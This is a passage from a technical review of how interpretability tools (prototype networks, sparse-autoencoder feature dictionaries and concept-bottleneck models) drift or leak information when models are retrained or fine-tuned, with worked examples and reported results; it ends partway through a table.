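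With only the penalty, ICICLE's average accuracy was 55.9%, almost the same as with a frozen backbone. The rest of its lead came from starting each new prototype close to an existing one, so that a new species' wing prototype, for example, begins near the old wing prototypes.

ICICLE also slows forgetting but doesn't stop it. In one run with four tasks, accuracy on the first task's species fell from 80.6% to 74.0%, then 62.2%, then 51.4%. In a run with ten tasks, first-task accuracy fell from 92.0% to 24.4%.

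A prototype that still highlights the right place can lose influence because its scores fall relative to those of newer prototypes. To correct for this, Rymarczyk and colleagues add a constant to the total scores of species from each earlier task. In one run without task information, this raised accuracy on the first task's species from 2.8% to 23.3% but lowered accuracy on later species.

More recent interpretable methods tend to freeze the backbone. *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) trains it on the first group of classes at most, and uses named concepts instead of prototypes. The concept layer continues to train on new photographs, so it could drift even though its inputs are stable. To limit this, *CI-CBM* adds a penalty that keeps the old concepts' outputs close to their previous values.

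With a frozen encoder, developers can also fit a new concept to photographs they have already deleted. For example, they might add the concept "webbed feet" when they introduce geese, after deleting their photographs of ducks. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, store a summary of how the encoder's features relate to one another and to the outputs of a vision-language model, which scores how well a description matches an image. From this summary, they can compute exactly the linear concept predictor they would get by refitting on every photograph, including those of ducks.

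On the bird data, this method recovered 48.5% of the vision-language model's matches between new concepts and old photographs. Keeping every photograph gave the same figure, while CI-CBM recovered 23.0%. The exact result depends on keeping the encoder frozen, because the stored summary would no longer describe a changed encoder's features.

### Retraining only the last layer

Developers who don't need new visual features can freeze both the backbone and the prototypes and change only the head. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, use this approach to let people edit a trained network. Their method, Proto-RSet, calculates a whole set of heads that perform almost equally well. If w is a vector of head weights, w* is the best such vector, and ℓ is the loss, the set is approximately

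½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*) ≤ θ − ℓ(w*),

where H describes how steeply the loss rises around w*, and θ is the highest loss the developers will accept. Geometrically, the set is an ellipsoid. To remove prototype j, Proto-RSet keeps only the heads in which that prototype's weight is zero. If there are none, it reports that removing the prototype would cost too much accuracy.

Removing a prototype leaves the pictures and similarity maps of the others unchanged, but it can change how much they influence the output. In one example, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight on prototype 415, which depicts something fairly different. The picture of prototype 415 was as accurate as before, but anyone who remembered it as minor evidence would have underestimated its influence.

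Donnelly and colleagues tested the method by adding coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, so that the network learned some prototypes of squares instead of birds. Thirty-one people removed an average of 81 prototypes each. The computation took 2.1 minutes on average, and validation accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points.

In a second test, on skin lesions, the researchers cut a network from 21 prototypes to 12, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. They then removed one more prototype that appeared to be medically irrelevant, despite a warning from Proto-RSet. Accuracy fell to 57.9% because the network depended on that prototype.

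Retraining the head with a penalty on the removed prototypes' weights was less reliable than fixing those weights at zero, because some of those prototypes still influenced the output afterward. None of these experiments added new classes.

### When close vectors do not look alike

A prototype's picture is informative only if patches with similar vectors also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, show that this condition can fail even before any retraining.

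In their noise test, they took a correctly classified bird whose head matched a head prototype. They then searched for a pixel change, too small for a person to notice, that would make the prototype match another part of the bird, such as its stomach. For each of 200 photographs, they tried this with the five highest-scoring prototypes and counted a success if they could move at least one prototype's match. They succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such noise cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

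An ordinary user would be unlikely to encounter this deliberate noise by accident, but the other test is closer to everyday practice. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of half the species, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. Compression leaves marks that people barely notice. The ResNet-34 network classified 82.1% of test photographs correctly when photographs of the same species were compressed, but only 46.1% when none were. Removing the compression also sharply lowered the scores of the best-matching prototypes.

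These prototypes displayed parts of birds, but their scores depended partly on the compression marks. The same could happen during retraining if photographs of new species come from a different camera or website. A prototype could keep highlighting the same wing while its score came to depend on the image format, and ICICLE's overlap measure might not detect the change. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, largely closed the accuracy gap. Accuracy was then 76.6% on the partly compressed photographs and 77.7% on the originals. The prototype scores also became steadier, though not completely steady.

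*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this instability by freezing the backbone and fitting a fixed-size dictionary of prototypes to its features before training a new head. In the paper, "prototype drift" partly means a change in a prototype's activation after a slight edit to the image. On its benchmark, where lower scores are better, activation change was 23.7 for ProtoPNet and 6.8 for ProtoQuant with a convolutional backbone. TesNet, an older prototype network, scored 3.4, so freezing the backbone is not the only way to make prototypes steadier. The benchmark changes the image but not the network, so it does not measure drift from retraining.

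### Prototypes that merge or rotate

Training can also erase the differences between prototypes. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* that long training on class labels pushes all the features of a class towards a single average vector. A species' prototypes then move towards that average too, and once separate head, wing and tail prototypes may all end up highlighting the same region.

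The paper's method, AMP, prevents this by keeping each class's prototypes at right angles to one another. But the prototypes can still rotate together, as the previous section described. In its simplest form, AMP scores a patch by summing the squares of its components along the prototypes. Suppose a patch has components of 0.6 and 0.8 along two prototypes, for a score of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the two prototypes rotate together by 45 degrees, the components become about 0.99 and 0.14. The prototypes now contribute about 0.98 and 0.02 to the patch's score, which is still 1.

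Jia and colleagues add weights that distinguish the prototypes, and two penalties. One makes each prototype respond to a small area, and the other discourages prototypes of the same class from responding to the same place. On the bird data, the full method scored 76.8 for consistency, a measure of whether a prototype highlights the same body part in different photographs. ProtoPNet scored 56.0, and AMP without the right-angle constraint scored 65.0. These networks learned all the species together, so the experiment did not test whether the constraints would keep a "wing" prototype on wings as the network learned new species.

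## What fine-tuning does to a fixed dictionary of sparse features

Most networks can run without a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whereas a prototype network needs its prototypes to classify. Researchers fit the SAE to a finished network and name its features. If developers later fine-tune the network, training it further on a new task, the SAE's dictionary and feature names stay the same, but the activations they describe change. This is another case of frozen weights with changing inputs, and researchers have measured it in both image and language models.

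### How the dictionary rewrites an activation

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Their SAE takes r, the vector of 512 numbers that CLIP's image network outputs for a photograph, and computes

s = TopK(W_e r)

r̃ = W_d s.

The matrix W_e has one row for each of 2,048 features, so W_e r gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so s lists the active features and their scores. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. Multiplying W_d by s adds up the 16 active directions, each scaled by its score, to produce the reconstruction r̃. Training the SAE minimizes the difference between r̃ and r. Many SAEs for language models replace TopK with a learned threshold for each feature, so the number of active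 features varies from word to word.

The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) measures how well the dictionary fits a set of activations:

FVU = Σ‖r_i − r̃_i‖² / Σ‖r_i − r̄‖².

The numerator is the dictionary's total squared error over all photographs i, and the denominator is the total squared error from always guessing the average activation r̄. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than guessing the average, and an FVU above 1 means it does worse.

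However, a high FVU can have a fairly harmless cause. Suppose the activations are single numbers, 4 for one photograph and 6 for another. Guessing the average, 5, for both gives a total squared error of 2. If the dictionary reconstructs them as 2 and 4, its error is 8 and the FVU is 4, even though it reproduces the difference between the photographs exactly. Fine-tuning that adds the same vector to every activation could have this effect.

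To measure *feature overlap*, Morelli and colleagues list the features active on each photograph before and after fine-tuning, calculate the share that appears in both lists, and average over photographs. If 8 of the 16 features on a typical photograph stay active and 8 others replace the rest, half of the original features remain active.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet

Morelli and colleagues trained the SAE on the original CLIP and froze it. They then fine-tuned CLIP's image network and a new classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied the same SAE to the fine-tuned network.

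The table also gives CKA and feature entropy. CKA compares the relationships among photographs in two models and equals 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. Feature entropy is lower when a few active features dominate the rest.

| Model | FVU | Feature overlap | CKA with original | Feature entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.63 |
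| Standard fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 2.67 |
| Weight averaging | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 2.66 |
| L2 penalty | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 2.36 |

After standard fine-tuning, the dictionary reconstructed activations less accurately than a constant guess, and only about a fifth of the features active on a typical photograph were the same as before. A rotation alone would have left CKA at 1, but it fell to 0.40, so no single rotation could have restored the dictionary's fit. CKA also subtracts the average activation before comparing, so a constant offset is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

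WiSE-FT averages each weight in the original model with the corresponding weight in the fine-tuned model. This recovered much of the geometry, but the dictionary still failed to explain most of the variance (FVU 0.65).

The simpler L2 penalty adds λ‖Δr‖² to the loss, where Δr is the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations for the same photograph. This kept the activations close to their original values. The dictionary reconstructed them nearly as well as before, but about a third of the active features changed.

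These results are compatible because TopK selects features by rank. Suppose that on one photograph the 16th-highest feature scores 0.31 and the 17th scores 0.30. A tiny shift in the activation can reverse their order, so that one replaces the other in the list. The reconstruction may barely change, because features near the cut-off contribute least to it. The L2 penalty doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the length of the shift, not on which features the shift affects.

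An overlap of 0.67 could therefore reflect real changes in what the model represents, or many small reversals near the cut-off. Adding random noise of the same size to the original activations would help separate the two, but Morelli and colleagues do not report this control.

### Penalising newly active features

Morelli and colleagues designed SAE-FT to control which features change as well as how far the activations move. During fine-tuning, each photograph goes through both the current model and a frozen copy of the original, and the frozen SAE turns the activations from both into features. SAE-FT then adds two terms to the loss.

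The first is the residual term,

L_resid = ‖Δr − W_d Δs‖²,

where Δs is the change in the feature scores. It is zero when the change in the features fully accounts for the change in the activation. Morelli and colleagues describe it as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary, but 2,048 directions in a space of 512 dimensions can probably combine to make any change at all. The term is useful because it is stricter than that. At most 32 features can be active before or after fine-tuning on a given photograph, and the change has to match what those features contribute.

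The second term penalises features that were inactive in the original model:

L_new = (1/p) Σ (1 − m_k)|s_k|.

Here p is the number of features, s_k is the current score of feature k, and m_k is 1 if the original model activated that feature on the same photograph and 0 if it didn't. Because TopK always selects 16 features, the model can avoid this penalty only by keeping the original 16, though it can still change their strengths freely.

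For example, the original CLIP might misclassify a fire truck as a pickup truck. SAE-FT can strengthen a "ladder" feature and weaken a "red paint" feature without a penalty from the second term of the loss, provided both features were already active. Activating a "fence" feature for the first time would add to the loss. In an actual case, the original model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and its schooner feature scored higher than its pirate-ship feature. After SAE-FT, the pirate-ship feature scored higher and the model classified the image correctly.

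SAE-FT classified 82.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for the original CLIP and 81.3% for standard fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues tested robustness on four variants of ImageNet, which include sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs. SAE-FT averaged 64.6% on these, compared with 59.5% for the original model and 59.1% for standard fine-tuning.

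The L2 penalty, which doesn't use a dictionary, achieved nearly all of this gain, reaching 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% on the variants. It also tied with SAE-FT on average when the ImageNet-trained models classified other image collections. SAE-FT had a clearer advantage on photographs from wildlife cameras, a task on which the original CLIP does badly. At camera locations outside the training data, SAE-FT scored 38.1 against 34.7 for the L2 penalty, although its score varied by about 1.6 between runs.

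The higher feature overlap, 0.78 against 0.67, is also limited evidence, because SAE-FT trains the model to keep an SAE's features active and Morelli and colleagues measured overlap with the same SAE. Measuring it with a second SAE, trained separately on the original CLIP, would be a more independent test. The choice of SAE affects the results. With 32 active features instead of 16, and no retuning of the penalties, accuracy on artistic renditions fell from 78.5% to 72.0%.

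### Small changes in activations, large changes in features

For language models, the question first came up when researchers wanted to reuse SAEs from base models on the chat models derived from them. Kissane and colleagues answered it in a 2024 post titled "SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models". Later papers cite the post as evidence both that dictionaries transfer and that they are fragile.

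In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-following model, separately on each of four tasks. Three of the tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had only 50. Chopra ran held-out text through the model before and after training, then used cosine similarity to measure how much the raw activations and the features from a frozen SAE had changed.

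| Task | Raw activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The raw activations hardly seemed to change, but the features did, possibly because a large component common to all text dominates the raw comparison. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first is always 10 and the second carries the information. If fine-tuning changes (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine similarity is still 0.98, although the informative part has reversed. A dictionary that subtracts the common component would detect the reversal. Thresholds can add to the effect, because a small shift can completely switch off a feature that was just above its threshold.

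Chopra also tried to identify which kinds of features changed. Chopra looked for directions of change that switched unusually many features on or off, took the ten most affected features for each direction, and sorted them by their published descriptions. This gave 30 affected features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, from which Chopra argues that training a model to refuse harmful requests disrupts early layers more than late ones. But the threefold difference follows from taking ten features per direction, since the method found three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The cosine similarities in the table show much more change in layer 22 for this task.

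In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a more selective effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, 817 worked mathematics problems, and tracked 28,672 features in one layer. The 100 features that changed most, about 0.3% of the dictionary, accounted for 25% of the total change.

When Zhang and colleagues set the most-changed features to zero, accuracy on mathematics problems dropped quickly, while setting random features to zero had little effect. The changed features therefore seem to matter for mathematics, but random features are a fairly weak comparison because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given text. A stricter test would use features that are equally active on mathematics but changed little.

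Zhang and colleagues could also predict many of the changes without fine-tuning. They put two worked solutions in the model's prompt and recorded which features responded differently. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among those that changed most after fine-tuning. This suggests that much of the change from fine-tuning consisted of increasing or decreasing the use of existing features, as already happens when the model's prompt changes.

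The results from Gemma and Qwen may be compatible. Chopra measured how much the whole list of features changed, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured how unevenly the change was spread. A few large feature changes could produce both a low cosine similarity and a high concentration. In Qwen, three-quarters of the change still lay outside the top 100 features.

### Using a dictionary to limit forgetting

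If a dictionary can show which features a task uses, developers can protect the others. In *From Weights to Features* (2026), Ning, Xue and colleagues tried this on a sequence of eight tasks, ranging from completing code to simplifying German text. They fine-tuned Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. The width of these thin matrices, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be.

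For each feature i, the method calculates a score m_i between 0 and 1 for how strongly the new task uses it. It then measures the feature's drift d_i, which is the average absolute change in its activation on the new task's text compared with the original model. In the version that stores no old data, the two added losses are

L_protect = (1/F) Σ (1 − m_i) max(0, d_i − ε_s)²

L_guide = (1/F) Σ max(0, ε_p m_i − d_i)²,

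where F is the number of features. The first loss applies mainly to features that the task doesn't use, and it is zero until their drift exceeds the allowance ε_s. The second applies to features that the task does use, and it pushes their drift up to a minimum set by ε_p. Without that minimum, the model could satisfy the protection loss by learning very little.

On Gemma, this feature-based method averaged 0.539 across all eight tasks at the end of training, compared with 0.379 with no protection. EWC, which protects individual weights, averaged 0.524, a gap from the feature-based method that is within the variation between runs. A version of the feature-based method that also stored activations from 200 examples of each old task averaged 0.559. It retained 97% of each task's earlier score on average, compared with 69% for the unprotected model.

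Each loss raised the model's score. In one run per combination, the model scored 0.351 with neither loss, 0.385 with only the second, 0.480 with only the first and 0.538 with both.

Ning and colleagues argue that it is better to protect features than weights, because most weights serve many tasks at once. They used the overlap between the directions involved to estimate how much protecting one task would restrict another task's features. Protecting a task's most important neurons restricted the other task's features 91% to 96% as much as its own. Protecting features instead reduced this to between 43% and 61%.

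This approach depends on a dictionary that already fits the model. The publicly available SAEs for Llama explained only about 57% of the variance in Ning and colleagues' data (an FVU of 0.43) before any of their fine-tuning. They trained a new SAE on the instruction-following model, and it explained about 90%.

### What makes the drift large or small

The clearest pattern across these studies is that drift grows with depth. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B for five rounds on text the model had generated in the previous round. A dictionary from before this training still fitted layer 5 well, but it fitted layer 12 moderately worse and layer 19 much worse. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked words. SAEs trained on the base version worked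 about as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version directly, except in the deepest layer tested.

Depth could also explain much of the damage in CLIP. Morelli and colleagues applied their dictionary to the image network's final output, where the changes from every layer had accumulated. The classifier that used this output was training at the same time, so it could adapt as the activations changed.

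The type of update may also matter, but no study here compares full fine-tuning with LoRA under otherwise equal conditions. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) compared LoRA ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Gemma-2-9B. The average change in the activations was about 18 times as long in layer 38 as in layer 5, but it barely depended on rank: in layer 38, it was 321 at rank 4 and 331 at rank 32. Limiting the rank of the weight update therefore did not keep the change in the activations small. These are absolute lengths, and residual-stream vectors usually get longer with depth, so the relative change probably grew by a factor of less than 18.

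Prasanth K also ran the changes in activations through SAEs trained on the base model. In every case, the reconstruction error was larger than the change itself. This is weak evidence that the base model's dictionary fails on the fine-tuned model, because these SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them.

Learning rate alone can't account for the results. CLIP's dictionary failed at a learning rate of 0.00001, while Chopra used 0.00002, Ning and colleagues mostly used 0.0001, and Prasanth K used 0.0002. The two highest rates were used with LoRA, which usually needs larger steps, so the rates aren't directly comparable. None of these studies varied only the learning rate. Aguilar did so when measuring forgetting, and halving the rate preserved much more of the old skill, so a lower rate would probably reduce feature drift too.

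The number of updates varied even more than the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 817 examples in batches of 256 for ten passes, or roughly 30 to 40 updates. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet took hundreds of thousands of updates. Most of the features therefore had much less opportunity to change in Qwen than in CLIP, whatever the learning rate.

The new training data also matter. Gupte and colleagues controlled for the amount of training with a second copy of each model, trained on real text for the same number of steps. The frozen dictionary fitted the copy trained on generated text increasingly badly compared with the copy trained on real text. The difference must come from the text, apart from chance variation, which they could not measure because they trained each sequence of models only once.

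This training was fairly destructive. After five rounds, the smaller of the two models, Pythia-160M, had a perplexity on real text 2.13 times that of its control. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a developer would have noticed a gap this large without looking at any features.

Chopra's four tasks offer weaker evidence about the distance between old and new training. After 400 examples of each task, the features in layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.740 for sentence comparison, 0.762 for refusals and 0.793 for mathematics. But there is no independent measure of how far each task is from the model's earlier training, so the order could have other causes.

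### When the name stops fitting

Fine-tuning can change how a feature fires, but its name can still be accurate. Suppose feature 50 in an image model stands for "ladder". If fine-tuning doubles its activation on fire trucks because ladders help to identify them, "ladder" is still accurate, but if the feature now responds to fences instead, the name is wrong. Both changes lower the cosine similarity between the old and new features and can change which features are in the top 16.

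FVU can't separate them either, since it measures only how well the features add up to the activation. A low FVU doesn't even show that the model still works. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed half the weights from Gemma 3 1B without retraining it, using a method that tends to keep weights with strong inputs. A frozen public SAE had an FVU of 0.011 on the original model and 0.024 on the pruned one. But perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000, so the pruned model could no longer predict text usefully.

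To test a feature's label directly, researchers could apply the frozen dictionary to the fine-tuned model, find the inputs that now activate the feature most, and check whether the label still describes them. They could also give the model labelled pictures of ladders and fences and compare the responses. The main measurements from Morelli, Chopra, Ning and their colleagues instead record how much features fire, and take the features' meanings from the original model. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a feature usually represents similar concepts after fine-tuning, citing earlier work on Gemma.

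The assumption matters most for methods that train against the dictionary. Ning and colleagues' guide loss requires features used by the new task to change by a minimum amount, but it doesn't specify how. A feature can meet the requirement by firing more strongly on the same words, or by firing on different ones.

Gupte and colleagues came closer to testing whether features keep their meaning. They kept one SAE frozen and adapted a copy of it to each new version of the model, which restored most of the lost reconstruction quality. They then tested whether a classifier could recognise a concept from one, two or five features, and from all of them.

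In Pythia, a classifier with access to every feature did about as well as in the control. With only one feature it did worse, and adapting the SAE did not fix this. The information was still present but less concentrated in single features. In Gemma-2-2B, adapting the SAE removed most of the drop in performance, and the results showed no consistent pattern across layers.

Gupte and colleagues use the earlier rotation argument to explain how the two results can diverge. Rotating the feature directions changes neither the reconstruction nor what a classifier can read from all the features together, but it can spread information from one feature over many. The test selects the best features anew for each model, so it shows whether *some* single feature still identifies a concept, but not whether the feature originally named for that concept still does.

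*Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (Horn and Elliott, 2024) follows individual features more directly. Horn and Elliott trained a one-layer language model on English and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories. They fitted a new SAE to each model and ran the same text through all of them. They counted a feature as persisting if its activations had a correlation above 80% with those of some feature in the new model.

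A feature for assigning a value to a variable persisted in both copies, but one for Python's error-handling keyword "except" did not. Its closest match in the Lua model had a correlation of only 41% and was far more active on other words. A change like this makes the feature's name wrong, because it affects what the feature responds to as well as how strongly it responds.

Only 959 of the original model's 16,384 features persisted in either copy. Fine-tuning did not necessarily destroy the rest, because training a new SAE can change the dictionary even if the model stays the same. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on identical models from different random starting weights, only 1% to 4% of features had a close match in the other dictionary. They compared the features' directions, whereas Horn and Elliott compared activations, so the percentages aren't equivalent. Still, without a second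 SAE trained on the unchanged model, nobody can tell how many of the missing features fine-tuning removed and how many the new SAE divided up differently.

A frozen dictionary avoids this problem because feature 50 keeps the same direction throughout. But a direction that survives may still have little influence on the output. Borobia and colleagues compared the 100 features whose directions best survived pruning with the 100 whose directions survived worst. They deleted one feature at a time and found that deleting those that survived best changed the model's predictions no more than deleting the others.

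## How concept scores come to carry information beyond their labels

A concept score can contain information that its true label doesn't. This is called leakage, and it can make the score fail even when rounding the score always gives the right label.

For example, suppose a network has to sort birds into two equally common species, and half the birds in each species have striped wings. Knowing whether a bird has stripes is then no help in naming its species. The network's stripe unit gives these scores:

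| Wing | Species | Stripe score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.1 |
| Plain | 1 | 0.3 |
| Striped | 0 | 0.7 |
| Striped | 1 | 0.9 |

A cut-off of 0.5 on the unit's score correctly classifies every bird as striped or not. But the score also fully determines the species, because 0.3 and 0.9 occur only for species 1.

The head's design determines whether it can use this information. A linear head that receives only this score can classify at most 75% of birds correctly, because the species alternates as the score rises. A head with a hidden layer can classify them all correctly. A linear head can too if it also receives the exact stripe label c from another unit, because the score minus 0.6c is always 0.1 for species 0 and 0.3 for species 1.

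### Measuring the extra information

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of leakage. Both use entropy and mutual information. Entropy, H(a), is the average number of bits needed to specify a. Mutual information, I(a, b), is the average number of bits that knowing a provides about b.

*Concept-task leakage* (CTL) is the extra information that a concept's score provides about the answer. If ĉ_i is the score for concept i, c_i is its true label and y is the answer, then

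CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i, y)/H(y) − I(c_i, y)/H(y)).

In the bird example, the two species are equally common, so H(y) is 1 bit. The score identifies the species, so I(ĉ, y) is also 1 bit, while the true stripe label provides 0 bits about the species. CTL is therefore 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the highest possible value. If the unit gave 0.1 for every plain wing and 0.9 for every striped one, CTL would be 0. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts.

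*Interconcept leakage* (ICL) is the extra information that two concepts' scores provide about each other:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

Suppose instead that each of the four stripe scores stood for a different combination of stripes and red plumage, with red plumage equally common among striped and plain birds. A separate "red" unit outputs 0.1 or 0.9. The stripe score then has an entropy of 2 bits, the red score has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two scores share 1 bit of information. Since the true labels share no information, ICL is 1/√(2 × 1) ≈ 0.71.

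These measures use scores singly or in pairs, so they can miss information that several scores carry together. Suppose the stripe score also records whether the background is dark, which is unrelated to species, and the red score also records whether "dark background" and "species 1" are both true or both false. If dark and light backgrounds are equally common, neither score alone provides any information about the species, and CTL and ICL are both 0, even though the two scores together identify the species.

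Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that would catch this:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

This is how much information all the scores together add about the answer beyond the true labels. It equals 1 bit in both the four-score example and the background example. To estimate it, the researchers train one classifier to predict the answer from the labels alone and another to predict it from the labels and scores, then compare their errors. The estimate depends on how good the classifiers are, and a few estimates on synthetic data were negative, even though the true value can't be.

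### Why joint training produces such codes

Joint training, which weights the concept error by λ, favours the extra information. We can see why by comparing the four-score unit with an ordinary unit that outputs 0.1 for plain wings and 0.9 for striped wings, using the standard logarithmic loss for both errors.

The ordinary unit has an average concept loss of 0.105, but the head can only predict the species at chance, which gives a species loss of 0.693. The four-score unit has a concept loss of 0.231, and a suitable head can bring the species loss close to 0. Using the four scores therefore adds 0.126λ to the total loss and removes about 0.693, so the total is lower whenever λ is below about 5.5.

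A larger λ doesn't necessarily remove the extra information, because the scores can move closer together. Until λ reaches about 137, a unit with scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99 has a lower total loss than one that outputs only 0.01 and 0.99. A difference of 0.01 may be hard for a head to use, but many heads receive logits instead of probabilities. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so the logits of 0.01 and 0.02 are 0.70 apart, and those of 0.001 and 0.002 are still 0.69 apart. The bird models from Koh and colleagues described earlier pass logits to the head.

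Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that the concept scores of jointly trained models carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They attributed this to the incentive created by the task and suggested training the concept predictor without the task.

The incentive is strongest when the concepts don't provide enough information to solve the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three independent yes-or-no concepts. The answer was "yes" when at least two of them were true, but the model had units for only two of the three. Using only the true labels of those two concepts, accuracy could not exceed 75%, because the labels agree and settle the answer half the time, and a guess is right only half the time otherwise. Yet the jointly trained model exceeded 90% when λ was 0.1 or less.

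The other two scores contained information about the missing concept. Each one predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even when each of the three concepts had its own unit, each unit predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6.

Parisini and colleagues varied several possible causes on three synthetic datasets:

- Increasing λ reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero. Above a λ of about 10, models sometimes learned the task poorly or leaked more.
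- Models that passed logits to the head had a higher minimum than models that passed probabilities.
- Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons.
- Using a linear head for a task that wasn't linear in the concepts increased it in seven of nine.

The last two matter especially for retraining. A developer who adds fifty species to a bird classifier usually keeps the concepts chosen for the original species. If those concepts don't distinguish the new species, or do so only in combinations that the head can't compute, joint retraining can reduce the classifier's error by putting the missing information into the existing scores. The concept labels can stay just as accurate while this happens.

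### Leakage from a frozen concept predictor

Sequential training removes this incentive, but Mahinpei and colleagues show that the scores can still carry information beyond their labels. Their test closely resembles freezing the encoder and concept layer and retraining the head.

In one experiment, the task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using two concepts that should have been useless, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The training and test images included no 4s or 5s, so the true label of both concepts was always "no". Half the remaining digits were odd, so a head that received the true labels could only guess and would be right 50% of the time. The head that received the frozen predictor's scores was right 69% of the time.

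A concept predictor outputs a probability that depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Two images on the same side of the boundary get the same label but usually different scores, and this difference carries information about other properties of the images.

Here, the scores roughly followed the direction in which the images varied most. An image's position along that direction correlated at −0.72 with the "4" score and −0.67 with the "5" score. That position alone was enough to classify 86% of digits correctly as odd or even, so a head could be expected to do fairly well with scores that partly preserved it.

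A second experiment shows how much of the input can pass through the concept scores. Each input was a point described by two numbers. There were three mutually exclusive concepts and a yes-or-no task whose boundary cut across them.

| What the classifier received | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept labels | 74.5% |
| Scores between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Unrestricted scores | 95.9% |
| The original two numbers | 99.3% |

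The concept predictor was only 87.0% accurate, yet its scores were far more useful than perfect labels. A plot of the unrestricted scores showed that the predictor had only slightly distorted the original arrangement of the points, so the head could learn almost the same boundary as a classifier without concepts. Someone who saw only the 95.9% figure might conclude that the three concepts explain the task well.

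Concept scores can carry information beyond their labels even when the concepts have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined concepts by dividing the space of possible images with random planes and labelling each image by the side it fell on. As they added more of these concepts, a head trained on the scores approached the 99% accuracy of a classifier that received the pixels.

As the number of random concepts grew, their true labels also became more useful, though never as useful as the scores. Makonnen and colleagues cite this as evidence that yes-or-no concepts leak too, but leakage here means only the advantage of the scores over the labels, which excludes information in the labels themselves.

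These were small networks on simple data, and the researchers trained each head from scratch instead of retraining an existing one. However, the mechanism only requires scores that vary among inputs with the same label. Freezing the predictor keeps the information in its scores constant but doesn't limit which parts a new head uses. The amount of leakage can also change with the task, because CTL depends on the answer y. A frozen stripe score that provides no extra information about the original species might separate two new species.

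### Correct concepts, worse predictions

Leakage causes problems when someone corrects a concept. In the four-score example, suppose a birdwatcher resets the unit's score using the percentile rule described earlier, which sets it to 0.1 for "absent" and 0.9 for "present". The head then assigns every plain bird to species 0 and every striped bird to species 1. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the birdwatcher and the original unit were both right about every wing.

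Parisini and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. They trained a separate head on the true concept labels to find the best accuracy that kind of head could reach. Then they gave the model's own head the true labels for every concept and measured how far its accuracy fell below that best. The table pairs models with nearly identical ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
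|---|---|---|---|---|
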